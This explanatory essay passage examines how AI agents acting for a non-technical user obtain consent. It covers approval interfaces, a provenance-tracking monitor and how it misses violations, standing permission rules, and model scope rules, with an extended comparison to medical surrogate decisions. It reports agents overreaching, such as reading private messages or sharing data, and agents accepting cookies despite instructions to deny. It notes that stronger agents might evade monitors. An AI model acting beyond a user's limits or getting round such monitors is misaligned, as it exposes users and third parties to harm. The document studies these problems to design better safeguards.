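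1. Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes her original restriction, "summary totals only", so she doesn't have to remember it.
2. Bind the approval to the exact action. The screen shows the real tool, file and recipient, taken from a separate record instead of the agent's description. If any of these changes after she approves, the system checks again.
3. Put the consequence together. One statement says that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give them to the auditor. It leaves her to judge whether that breaks her restriction.
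4. Keep every claim checkable. She can open the recorded steps behind the statement, and the screen marks any missing evidence as missing.

To test it, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six that violated the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing.

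| Interface | What it showed | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | Also the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's instructions and every earlier step, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
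| Consequence summary (the Ledger) | The same facts as the log, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With a conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the violations. The log alone brought the rate down to 32.5 percent, so most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary contained no facts that the log lacked, so comparing the two shows the effect of organising the facts.

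That effect is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Under their model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8, a range called the 95 percent credible interval. The interval for the gain in comprehension also includes zero. The evidence for a saving of about five seconds per decision was slightly stronger. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory, so the summary looks promising but has not yet been shown to be better than a log.

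The summary also did not help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the summary or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. The farmer would need that explanation as a short spoken story.

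Participants who saw more information also refused slightly more legitimate requests. This matters more outside the study, where far fewer than half of all requests will be violations. If one request in a hundred were a violation and people otherwise behaved as they did in the study, 1,000 requests would include ten violations. Users of the conventional prompt would approve five or six of them and refuse about 82 legitimate actions. Users of the summary would approve two or three and refuse about 140. The summary would therefore lead to about nineteen extra refusals of legitimate actions for each violation it prevented, which might be justified for a bank account but hardly for a calendar. Real users would probably also catch fewer violations than this, because they would have got used to approving requests.

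### The monitor behind the summary

Every consequence statement in the user study was correct. In a real product, a monitor would have to work out each consequence, and a violation it missed would never appear on the screen. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested their monitor separately, without human participants.

The monitor records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files each file may have come from. When the agent reads two files and then writes a third, the monitor treats the new file as derived from both, even if the agent copied from only one, so that private data cannot lose its label. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". If part of the record is missing, it returns "unknown" rather than "allowed".

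The monitor raised the alarm at 107 of the 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's instructions, missed seven and answered "unknown" at six. It also raised five false alarms at 120 harmless points. It caught 95 percent of local violations and 86 percent of cumulative ones. The rate for cumulative violations fell to 60 percent without the links between files, and to 20 percent without any memory of earlier steps. A user who sees a prompt describing only the next action is in much the same position as the monitor without memory.

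Hossain and colleagues then let the monitor block actions by itself. They ran two small language models as agents, with 120 malicious runs each. Blocking reduced the runs in which unauthorised actions went through from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the record was incomplete, the monitor caught only 64 percent of cumulative violations, and it blocked everything it was unsure about, so only 77 percent of legitimate runs finished. Many real apps would not give a monitor a complete record. Both models were much weaker than the best current agents, which might find ways around the monitor that these models did not.

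The study participants and the monitor took different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, participants who saw a correct statement of the consequence approved almost a quarter of the violations. When a system has already detected that an action would break the user's instruction, it seems unwise to rely on her to notice the conflict. The system should block the action and tell her why, and she can then change the instruction. Her judgement is more useful when the monitor's result is uncertain, or when she never gave an instruction that covers the case.

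A summary could also mislead the farmer. If it sounded confident but left out the contact list, she would have even less reason to worry than with a bare prompt. Hossain and colleagues say the next step should be to show people wrong or incomplete summaries and count how many they catch. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that people would miss many of them.

### What a "yes" can authorise

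A user with no technical background can authorise an action through a prompt if she recognises the action from ordinary life and the prompt states everything important about it. The farmer knows what it means to pay the seed merchant a certain sum for two bags of maize. If she says yes, the assistant may make that payment, but it may not save the merchant's account details or order again next season.

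When asked for approval, a user can also refuse an action she cannot evaluate if something feels wrong. So it is worth pausing to ask before an irreversible step, at least when enough is at stake to justify the interruption.

But the farmer's "yes" cannot authorise a result she has no way of seeing. Even on Millum and Bromwich's undemanding account of consent, a person must know what she is permitting. If the farmer agrees to "send the form" without knowing that it contains her contacts, she has permitted the assistant to send a form, but not to hand over her relatives' numbers. She could approve all twelve steps of the application this way without agreeing to the loan as a whole. A long run of approvals does not show what she wants, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so an assistant should not treat it as permission to stop asking.

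The user cannot evaluate some risks, such as those of the lender's unpublished score, however well the assistant words the prompt. Her approval shows only that she was willing to go ahead, so neither the lender nor the phone company should treat it as evidence that the risk is acceptable.

For the seed loan, it would be better to ask one good question than twelve poor ones. Anthropic's data give this some support: users rejected 39 percent of the plans that its agent proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste in software design, but people evidently do think about a plan. The assistant should put its question before anything leaves the phone, and start from what the farmer said she wanted:

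"You told me that nobody should bother your family. This lender wants all the numbers in your phone, and it may call those people if you pay late. Once I send the numbers, I cannot get them back. Do you want to change what you told me, or shall I look for another lender?"

The fourth design principle requires that she be able to check this by opening a log, but she cannot. If the assistant read the log aloud, she would have to hold a dozen technical steps in her head. She could ask how it knows, but the one- or two-sentence answer would come from the same assistant. Someone she trusts, such as a literate relative or a farm adviser, should be able to look at the log on the phone before she decides.

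## Consent given in advance and agents that agree on a user's behalf

The farmer can't always be available to answer a question. A lender may reply while she is in the field, and she may want the assistant to buy small supplies all season without calling her each time. In both cases the assistant needs authority she gave beforehand, so she has to agree to actions before she knows their details. Medical researchers faced the same problem when people began giving blood and tissue to biobanks for studies not yet designed.

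### Broad, dynamic and meta-consent

A biobank may use one donor's sample in many studies over several decades. Tracing donors for each study would be expensive, and some will have moved or died. Under broad consent, a donor agrees once to future research of a general kind, within stated limits. An ethics committee usually reviews the later studies, and the donor's only remaining decision is whether to withdraw. A 2017 revision of the US federal rules on research explicitly allows broad consent for stored samples and data that could identify someone.

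Critics object that nobody can be informed about a study that doesn't exist yet. Defenders reply that the donor is agreeing to a system, and that she can understand who runs it, what they may do and who checks them. Manson and O'Neill's idea of consent as a limited waiver fits this reply well. On Dougherty's view, the donor must also know roughly how large the risks are. She can often estimate this for a stored sample, because the main risk is a data breach, whichever study uses the sample. The risk of a loan depends almost entirely on which loan it is, so a farmer who said "get me any seed loan" would not know how much she was risking.

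Under dynamic consent, researchers send participants each new request through a website or app, where people can also change earlier answers and follow what happens to their samples. People therefore make nearly every decision when a request arrives. This works only if they can use the website or app and read later requests as carefully as the first.

In 2015, the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent, in which people choose in advance how researchers should ask for their consent. Someone might want a separate request for every genetic study, give broad consent for public hospitals to reuse her health records, and refuse commercial research outright. These choices determine how much she still has to decide later.

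The standing rules in some AI agents work much like meta-consent. If the farmer sets "allow" for buying seed, she gives broad consent to that kind of purchase. If she sets "ask", the agent checks with her each time, as in dynamic consent, and if she sets "never", she refuses in advance. But no ethics committee reviews what an assistant does under an "allow" rule, so she lacks the independent protection that Sreenivasan relied on.

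### What people choose when they can set rules

In August 2026, Yan tested standing rules on 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants used one of three permission designs:

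- Per-action approval (34 people): the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Automated review (44 people): a language model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- User-written rules (35 people): before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

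User-written rules gave the weakest protection, blocking about 40 percent of the overreach, compared with 60 percent for per-action approval and 54 percent for automated review. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting them.

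Participants had mostly chosen to decide case by case. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for everything. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, bringing the total that went through to 148.

People who had written rules were also more likely to approve each of the seven actions when the assistant asked:

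| Overreach action | Approved under per-action approval | Approved under automated review | Approved under user-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
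| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this difference could come from who received the prompts. Anyone who set "never" for private information saw no request to read private messages, so those who saw one may have been more relaxed about privacy. But this can't explain the whole difference. Seventeen people approved the reading of private messages and two had set "allow", so the assistant read them for 19 of 35 people, or 54 percent. Under per-action approval, it read them for 12 of 34, or 35 percent.

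Yan's data do not show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger. An experiment could test this by having some people write rules and then showing everyone the same prompts.

The study has other limits. No real money or messages were involved. Yan added some people to the rules group later without random assignment, although the gaps were larger, at 25 and 19 points, among the 94 people from the original recruitment. The study also counts any action beyond the task as overreach, even if the user authorised it. For example, someone who saw an offer of travel insurance and decided that she wanted it has authorised the purchase, even though she never asked for it. But outcomes under the rules matched participants' earlier stated preferences no better than outcomes under automated review did.

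Yan describes the result as a gap between preference and commitment. A participant who sets "ask" for private information has expressed a preference to make the decision herself, but she has not committed to an answer. When the assistant proposes to read her messages for some helpful-sounding purpose, no earlier decision counts against it. Rules that did settle the answer stopped 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered, while people facing "ask" prompts stopped 66 of 199. The two figures come from different people and actions, so the comparison is rough.

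People had good reason not to commit in advance. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride they had requested. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known that no useful request would come. Yan suggests narrower rules, perhaps built from experience. After a user has approved several messages to one person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else. Before she chooses an "ask" rule, it could also show her examples of what the rule will send back to her.

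A standing rule works best for the farmer where her answer would be the same every time. She can confidently set the rule "never give my contacts to a company" without understanding any particular company. Loans don't suit a standing rule, because "never borrow" would stop her from getting seed and "always borrow" would be reckless. The assistant should offer her rules like the one about contacts and ask her about each loan separately. It should not judge the rules by how much control she feels she has, because Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs.

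### Matching a rule to an action

A rule in plain language has no effect until a program determines which tool calls it covers. In the main experiment, Yan set these matches by hand. Yan also built a working version in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and input format and labels what the tool can do. On 100 tools the model had not seen, its main label agreed with human judges 90 percent of the time.

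In a simulation on the full set of 120 tools, a "never" rule still failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the misses to 11 percent but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. When the model labelled ten ambiguous tools repeatedly, its action labels for five of them changed between runs. Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be the only security boundary.

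This version labels tools, not individual calls, which would be a problem for the seed loan. The assistant applies by submitting a form, and a tool that submits forms probably counts as sending information. If the farmer has set "never" for spending money, that rule might not apply, even though the form authorises the lender to take money from her account for months. A rule about debts would have to depend on what the form contains.

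### A scope that both sides understand

Besides letting users write rules, a developer can train the model to agree on limits with users. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Its October 2025 version required any autonomous work to stay within a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy" shared by the assistant and the user. The scope had to define which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, what it could spend or access, and when it had to pause for clarification or approval.

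OpenAI proposed recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. Every scope needed a time limit, after which the assistant would stop until the user confirmed a new scope. The assistant could not go beyond the scope without approval, even if that seemed best for the user. If it handed work to other agents, they had to keep to the same scope and obey any order to stop.

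Under a companion rule, the assistant should minimize side effects, such as spending money, sending email or including sensitive data in a request to a website. It should also prefer actions it can reverse. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete six months of promotional email, and it offers to archive the messages instead so that she can recover them.

OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users must keep confirming trivial actions and get used to saying yes. But the Spec is partly a target, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, so a particular assistant may not follow a given rule.

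The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it similar to the earlier version in philosophy and practice. Under the new version, the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, which is useful when one agent directs others.

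In 2025, the rule on side effects was a root-level rule, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model could override. It is now a user-level rule, which has less authority. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he passes on an AI model's opinion that it makes little practical difference because users could already permit the same things. In 2025, both businesses and users could explicitly override user-level rules. If that remains true, the phone company could tell its assistant to be less careful about side effects, and the farmer would never see the instruction.

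"Mutually understood" is a demanding standard, and OpenAI has also described the principle more loosely. When OpenAI introduced it in September 2025, its *Model Release Notes* (2026) compared the assistant to a consultant who may act only with the client's "explicit or implicit agreement" on permitted actions, sub-goals and costs. One of the Spec's examples of a scope is a coding tool in which the user has switched on automatic changes. A programmer who uses that setting probably knows what it does, but a farmer who opens a loan service on her phone has not implicitly agreed to its usual practices, because she does not know what they are.

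In another of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes dates, a hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a day to finish the bookings. The user can check every line because he knows what flights and hotels are. The same kind of proposal works badly for a loan. A loan costs the farmer nothing on the day she takes it, so a limit on immediate spending would not stop a ruinous one. She would need limits on the total she repays, the largest single debit and how early the debits may start.

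She could not check a limit on what the lender may infer from her payment records, however well the assistant worded it. For her, then, a mutually understood scope has to be a small one. The assistant should leave out whatever she can't understand, and should not treat her agreement to the whole as covering it. It might say:

"Until Saturday, I can look for seed loans and ask what they cost. I will not give anyone your contacts or your payment records. I will not say yes to a loan. On Saturday I will stop and tell you what I found."

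She can repeat this back, and she doesn't need to understand credit scoring to follow it. The drawback is that some lenders will not quote a price without seeing her records, and a good offer may expire before Saturday. In either case, the assistant should ask her about that particular choice. Under the 2025 Spec, it could not accept the offer first and explain later, even if the loan was plainly the best one available.

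### When the agent meets an "I agree" button

Cookie banners show what can happen when the user has set no limit. A cookie is a file that a website stores in the browser, often to track people online, and many sites ask for consent before setting one. Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, ran 24,120 trials in which browsing agents visited mock websites to check the weather, shop or look through social feeds, and a consent request blocked each page. They call an agent's answer to such a request "invisible consent" when the user doesn't know that the question came up.

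Without any instruction about privacy, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5 percent of the trials in which they explicitly dealt with the request. When the researchers told them that they must deny all cookies, they still accepted in 14.4 percent. The design of the request had a large effect, as seven of the nine designs show:

| Design of the consent request | Accepted without a privacy instruction | Accepted despite an instruction to deny |
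|---|---|---|
| No button to decline | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Choices ticked in advance | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative wording | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Plain version for comparison | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Banner about the consequences | 24.6% | 2.8% |

When the agent had no instruction, the page's designer had a large influence on what it agreed to. The banner about consequences reduced acceptance more than any other design, and a summary of consequences also seemed to help the people in Hossain and colleagues' study. A company that wants consent has little reason to use such a banner.

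The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. Four accepted cookies in 8 percent of trials or fewer when told to deny them, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in only 1.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted in 25.6 percent of trials, compared with 2.7 percent for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so greater capability did not guarantee that a model would follow the instruction. Mock sites with a blocking request don't represent the whole web, so these rates do not predict how often an agent will accept tracking in ordinary use.

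Accepting a cookie is usually a minor matter, but an agent can accept a whole page of loan terms with the same kind of click on a single "I agree" button. The 46.7 percent is the most worrying figure for the farmer, because lenders rarely offer a button to refuse one clause and accept the rest. An agent told to protect her contacts and get her a loan may find that the page allows only one of these. It should then stop and tell her. An instruction in the prompt makes this more likely but, as Saito and colleagues point out, does not guarantee it.

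### Whom the click binds

European law has no special category for an AI agent that accepts terms. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains that the agent is not a legal person, so the consent always comes from a human or a company. Rida applies the ordinary law of representation, in which one party acts for another under a mandate. The agent's click binds the user if it falls within the authority she gave and the seller has followed the rules for online contracts, which include telling her the terms and letting her correct mistakes. If the agent goes beyond its authority, the contract generally does not bind her.

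This protection has an exception called apparent authority. A person may have to honour a deal that her representative had no right to make if the other side reasonably believed the representative had that right. Suppose the farmer lived in the EU and told her assistant never to share her contacts, but it shared them anyway while signing for the loan. The lender could argue that it had good reason to trust the application, because it came from her own phone and account and did not mention the limit she had set.

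EU rules on digital identity may eventually help. They provide for an electronic wallet that can hold official statements about a person, and Rida suggests that one of these could state that an agent may spend up to €100 on her behalf. A lender that checked the wallet could not easily claim to have believed the agent could spend more. However, European countries are still setting up the system, and a spending limit would not cover contacts unless someone added that too.

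The law of representation may also not be the right starting point. Rida describes an AI agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will, which suggests a tool rather than a representative. If the assistant is a representative, the farmer can rely on the limits of its mandate. If it is only a tool, the lender can say that the click was hers, and she would have to argue that she made a mistake or was deceived. She might also have a claim against whoever supplied the assistant. Contract law differs among EU countries, so courts may reach different answers.

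US law tends to treat software as a tool. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that American courts often consult, says a computer program is an instrument of the person using it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, likewise binds people to contracts that their software makes. It lets a person undo an error she made when dealing with another party's automated system if that system gave her no chance to correct it. But she must act promptly and must not have benefited from the deal, so a borrower who had already spent the money on seed probably could not undo the loan. The provision also covers a person's own error, and it is unclear how far it would help someone whose software had ignored her instructions.

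Data protection law has stricter requirements for consent than contract law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company relying on it must be able to prove it was given. The instruction "Get me a loan" doesn't specify who may receive the farmer's data, which data they may use or for what purpose. A court could therefore find that she owes the money but never validly consented to the lender's use of her contacts. The lender might claim another legal ground, such as needing the data to perform the contract, but it is hard to see why it would need her cousin's number for that. Her cousin, who has not been asked, also has rights over the number.

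Invalid consent can still have practical effects. Saito and colleagues note that tracking systems often treat an agent's click as permission, whether or not it is legally valid. A lender that has received the contact list can start calling the people on it long before any court examines how it got their numbers.

### Taking permission back

Consent in advance is easier to justify if the person can change her mind. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal stops further use of the data based on that consent but does not make earlier use unlawful. If the company then erases the data, it must notify everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

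These duties apply to companies, but an order to stop also has to reach the software. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when a user withdraws consent partway through a task, another agent may continue as if she hadn't, and recipients may already have stored her data. Suppose the farmer's assistant asks a second agent to compare lenders, and that agent passes three applications to three other agents. The farmer then says, "Stop, I don't want a loan." Her assistant stops at once, but the second agent may get the message only after it has passed on her details. The other three may have no way of receiving it, because each has its own copy of the original permission.

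There are two main ways to build this better. Each agent could check a central record before every important step, so that one change to the record stops all of them. Agents that can't reach the record would be blocked, though, which matters in a village with a poor connection. Alternatively, each permission could expire after a short time unless the farmer renews it, so that an agent loses its authority even if it doesn't receive her instruction to stop. The time limit in OpenAI's 2025 Spec would have this effect if every agent in the chain enforced it. But short limits require more frequent renewals, which people may also come to approve automatically.

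Neither design can retrieve data that has already left the phone or cancel a signed contract. When the farmer says "stop", she could mean that the assistant should stop looking, that the lender should delete her contacts, or that she no longer wants the loan, and she may not distinguish between these. Ending the assistant's authority does not stop a debit that the lender is already entitled to take. EU consumers can withdraw from most credit agreements within 14 days if they repay the money with interest, but someone has to tell the lender in time.

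When the farmer says "stop", the assistant should therefore end its own work and order every agent it has used to stop, repeating the order until each one confirms. It should then tell her which companies already have her details, whether any loan is in force and how long she has to cancel it, and offer to send the cancellation and the requests for deletion. If an agent has not answered, the assistant should tell her that too, because an application may still be on its way to a lender.

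## Surrogate decisions and how accurate they are

Comprehension checks, approval prompts and standing rules all need an answer from the user, given now or earlier, but a surrogate decides without one. Doctors have long relied on surrogates for patients who are unconscious or have advanced dementia. To measure how accurate surrogates are, researchers ask patients and their relatives the same questions separately.

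### Who decides, and by what standard

Patients can appoint a surrogate while they still have capacity. If they haven't appointed one, most US states give clinicians a ranked list of relatives to turn to (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Relatives seem the natural choice because they usually know the patient best, the decision affects them too, and most patients want them to decide.

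Surrogates usually work through three standards in order:

1. Stated instructions. If the patient has said what she wants, perhaps in an advance directive (a document listing treatments she would accept or refuse), the surrogate follows that.
2. Substituted judgment. If she left no instruction that fits, the surrogate chooses what she would have chosen.
3. Best interests. If nobody can tell what she would have chosen, the surrogate chooses what is best for her.

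England's Mental Capacity Act instead uses a single best-interests test that includes the person's wishes. In Singapore, doctors deciding on resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests but do not have to follow her care plan or the proxy she appointed, according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026).

Many people never write instructions, and no document covers every situation. When instructions don't settle a decision, the surrogate has to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question (what would this patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that we ought to do what the patient would have decided). A surrogate can correctly judge what the patient would have decided and still reject the claim that we ought to do it.

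Suppose the farmer were unconscious in hospital as the rains approached, and her brother had to decide about the seed loan. Under substituted judgment he would probably accept, because he knows she has twice borrowed on bad terms to avoid missing a season. If he went by her best interests, he would probably refuse, because the debits begin when she has nothing to sell. If she had once told him never to give her contacts to a company, that instruction would come first under the usual order and rule out this lender.

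Real surrogates do not always follow this order. Goldberg, Macis and colleagues (2025) analysed written answers to a national survey about end-of-life care and found that surrogates often based their decisions on the stage of dementia, the quality of life they perceived and their own experiences, instead of the patient's preferences. Stress also affects their decisions. One man in Sim and colleagues' study knew that his mother wanted a quiet death, but he panicked in her final hours and told the doctor the wrong thing.

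### How often surrogates are right

Most studies of surrogate accuracy use imagined situations, because an unconscious patient can't say whether her surrogate chose what she would want. A patient says whether she would want, for example, cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR, an emergency attempt to restart the heart) if she were in a coma, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer. In a systematic review, Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 percent of the time.

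Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and talking about treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. In several studies doctors were less accurate than relatives, so understanding the treatment evidently does not make up for not knowing the patient.

Later work supports the overall figure but makes it more plausible that conversation helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of people with dementia and of people imagining that they had it, and found a median accuracy of 71 percent. In one study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high among those who had talked in detail about end-of-life care, equivalent to the difference between 60 and about 74 percent accuracy. But in a study of 2,750 couples, the partners of people who had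 discussed their preferences were less uncertain but made just as many mistakes. Families who talk may also be closer in other ways, so the 300-pair study doesn't prove that talking helped.

Surrogates may also predict better when they can see the situation they are deciding about. In one study in the review, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The study had only 14 pairs, so it proves little, but it makes sense that surrogates need to understand the situation as well as the person. The farmer's brother could know her perfectly and still guess wrong if he thought the debits started after harvest.

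Surrogates also tend to overrate what they know. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but the share who were right ranged from 35 to 81 percent, depending on the wish. People who were more confident were more often right, but the link was weak.

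More than 90 percent of the scenarios in Shalowitz and colleagues' review concerned treatment to save or prolong life, so its 68 percent accuracy figure does not show how well surrogates predict other kinds of decisions. A brother who has watched his sister borrow money for years, for example, might predict her views on borrowing better than her views on ventilators.

### Why high agreement can mean little

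If most patients want the same thing, a surrogate who guesses that preference every time will be right far more often than a coin toss, which would be right half the time, without knowing anything about the particular patient. An accuracy of 68 percent therefore may not reflect even modest knowledge of what that patient wants.

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 pairs in a Michigan emergency department. None of the patients was there for a stroke. Each pair imagined that the patient was having one, and the first scenario offered a choice between tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and no treatment. The answers matched in 96 percent of pairs:

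| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate wanted it | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate refused it | 4 | 1 |

In each group, 195 of the 200 people (97.5 percent) said yes. If we randomly paired each surrogate with a stranger from the other group, the pairs would agree 95.1 percent of the time (0.975 × 0.975 for both saying yes, plus 0.025 × 0.025 for both saying no).

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a pair achieves:

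kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.960 − 0.9513) / (1 − 0.9513), or 0.18. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than that of strangers.

Bryant and colleagues think kappa is too harsh here because it falls sharply when nearly everyone gives the same answer, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. They prefer AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.96 here. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often a surrogate's decision would match the patient's. But the usual argument for having a relative decide is that they know the patient, and kappa is better for testing that.

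The patients who most need a surrogate to know them are those who want something unusual. Only one of the five patients who refused the drug had a surrogate who also refused it. Five people are too few for a reliable rate, but the other three scenarios, recalculated from the study's counts, look much the same:

| Choice | Surrogate matched patient | Always giving the patients' most common answer | Kappa | Patients with the less common answer whose surrogate matched |
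|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 2 of 19 |
| Drug or an ordinary randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 9 of 43 |
| Drug or a trial that shifts patients towards the better treatment | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 41 of 84 |

In all four cases, a stranger who guessed the most popular answer would have been right more often than the surrogate. Yet the surrogates rated their certainty between 7.5 and 8.4 out of 10. The study may slightly understate their accuracy. They heard the scenarios in the same words as the patients, so some may have given their own preferences, and they had no time to think or talk it over.

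Testing an AI agent as a stand-in for its user by how often it matches the user's decisions can be misleading in the same way. Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve more than nine in ten of its permission requests. A program that approved every request would therefore match their decisions more than nine times in ten, but it would never stop a dangerous command.

### Predicting from similar people

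If the most popular answer can predict a patient's wishes more accurately than a relative can, perhaps a computer should supply it. A patient preference predictor uses other people's preferences to estimate what a patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues built a very simple one, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual, not even her age.

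In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent. Both scored above the usual 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier. Shalowitz and colleagues also had to turn vague descriptions such as "unlikely" into predictions, which gave them some freedom in applying the rule. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on relatives, because a one-sentence rule about Americans in general was as accurate as they were.

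Later proposals add personal characteristics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a plan by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler to survey many people about their background, health, values and treatment preferences, then compare an incapacitated patient with them. A doctor might learn that 90 percent of similar people would refuse a ventilator. The surrogate could treat this prediction as advice, or the prediction could replace the surrogate. People could choose between these two uses in an advance directive.

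*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a test of three models that predict whether a person wants CPR, using data from 1,811 Swiss people. The first model was trained on demographic facts, the second on the sort of data found in medical records, and the third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's wishes more accurately than their partners did, and the best was right 70.6 percent of the time.

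That figure should also be compared with a baseline. In Meier and colleagues' sample from the same Swiss survey, 63.3 percent of respondents wanted CPR. If the larger sample was similar, always guessing "yes" would have been right about 63 percent of the time, and the best model improved on that by around seven points. That is a real gain, but it doesn't show that the model can predict a particular person's wishes well.

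Some critics object to predicting a patient's preferences statistically, even when the predictions are accurate. They think a decision respects the patient's autonomy only if it rests on her own values, and statistical predictions draw on other people's answers. A daughter who says "Mum hated hospitals" may be wrong about whether her mother would want a ventilator, but her judgment is based on her mother's own attitudes.

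### Predicting from a person's own words

Partly to meet this objection, a group of bioethicists proposed a personalised predictor, a language model that would be further trained on a patient's own emails, posts and records and then asked what she would choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea against its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They accept that rewording a question can change the model's answer, but point out that it can change people's answers too. They want researchers to build such predictors and compare them with human surrogates.

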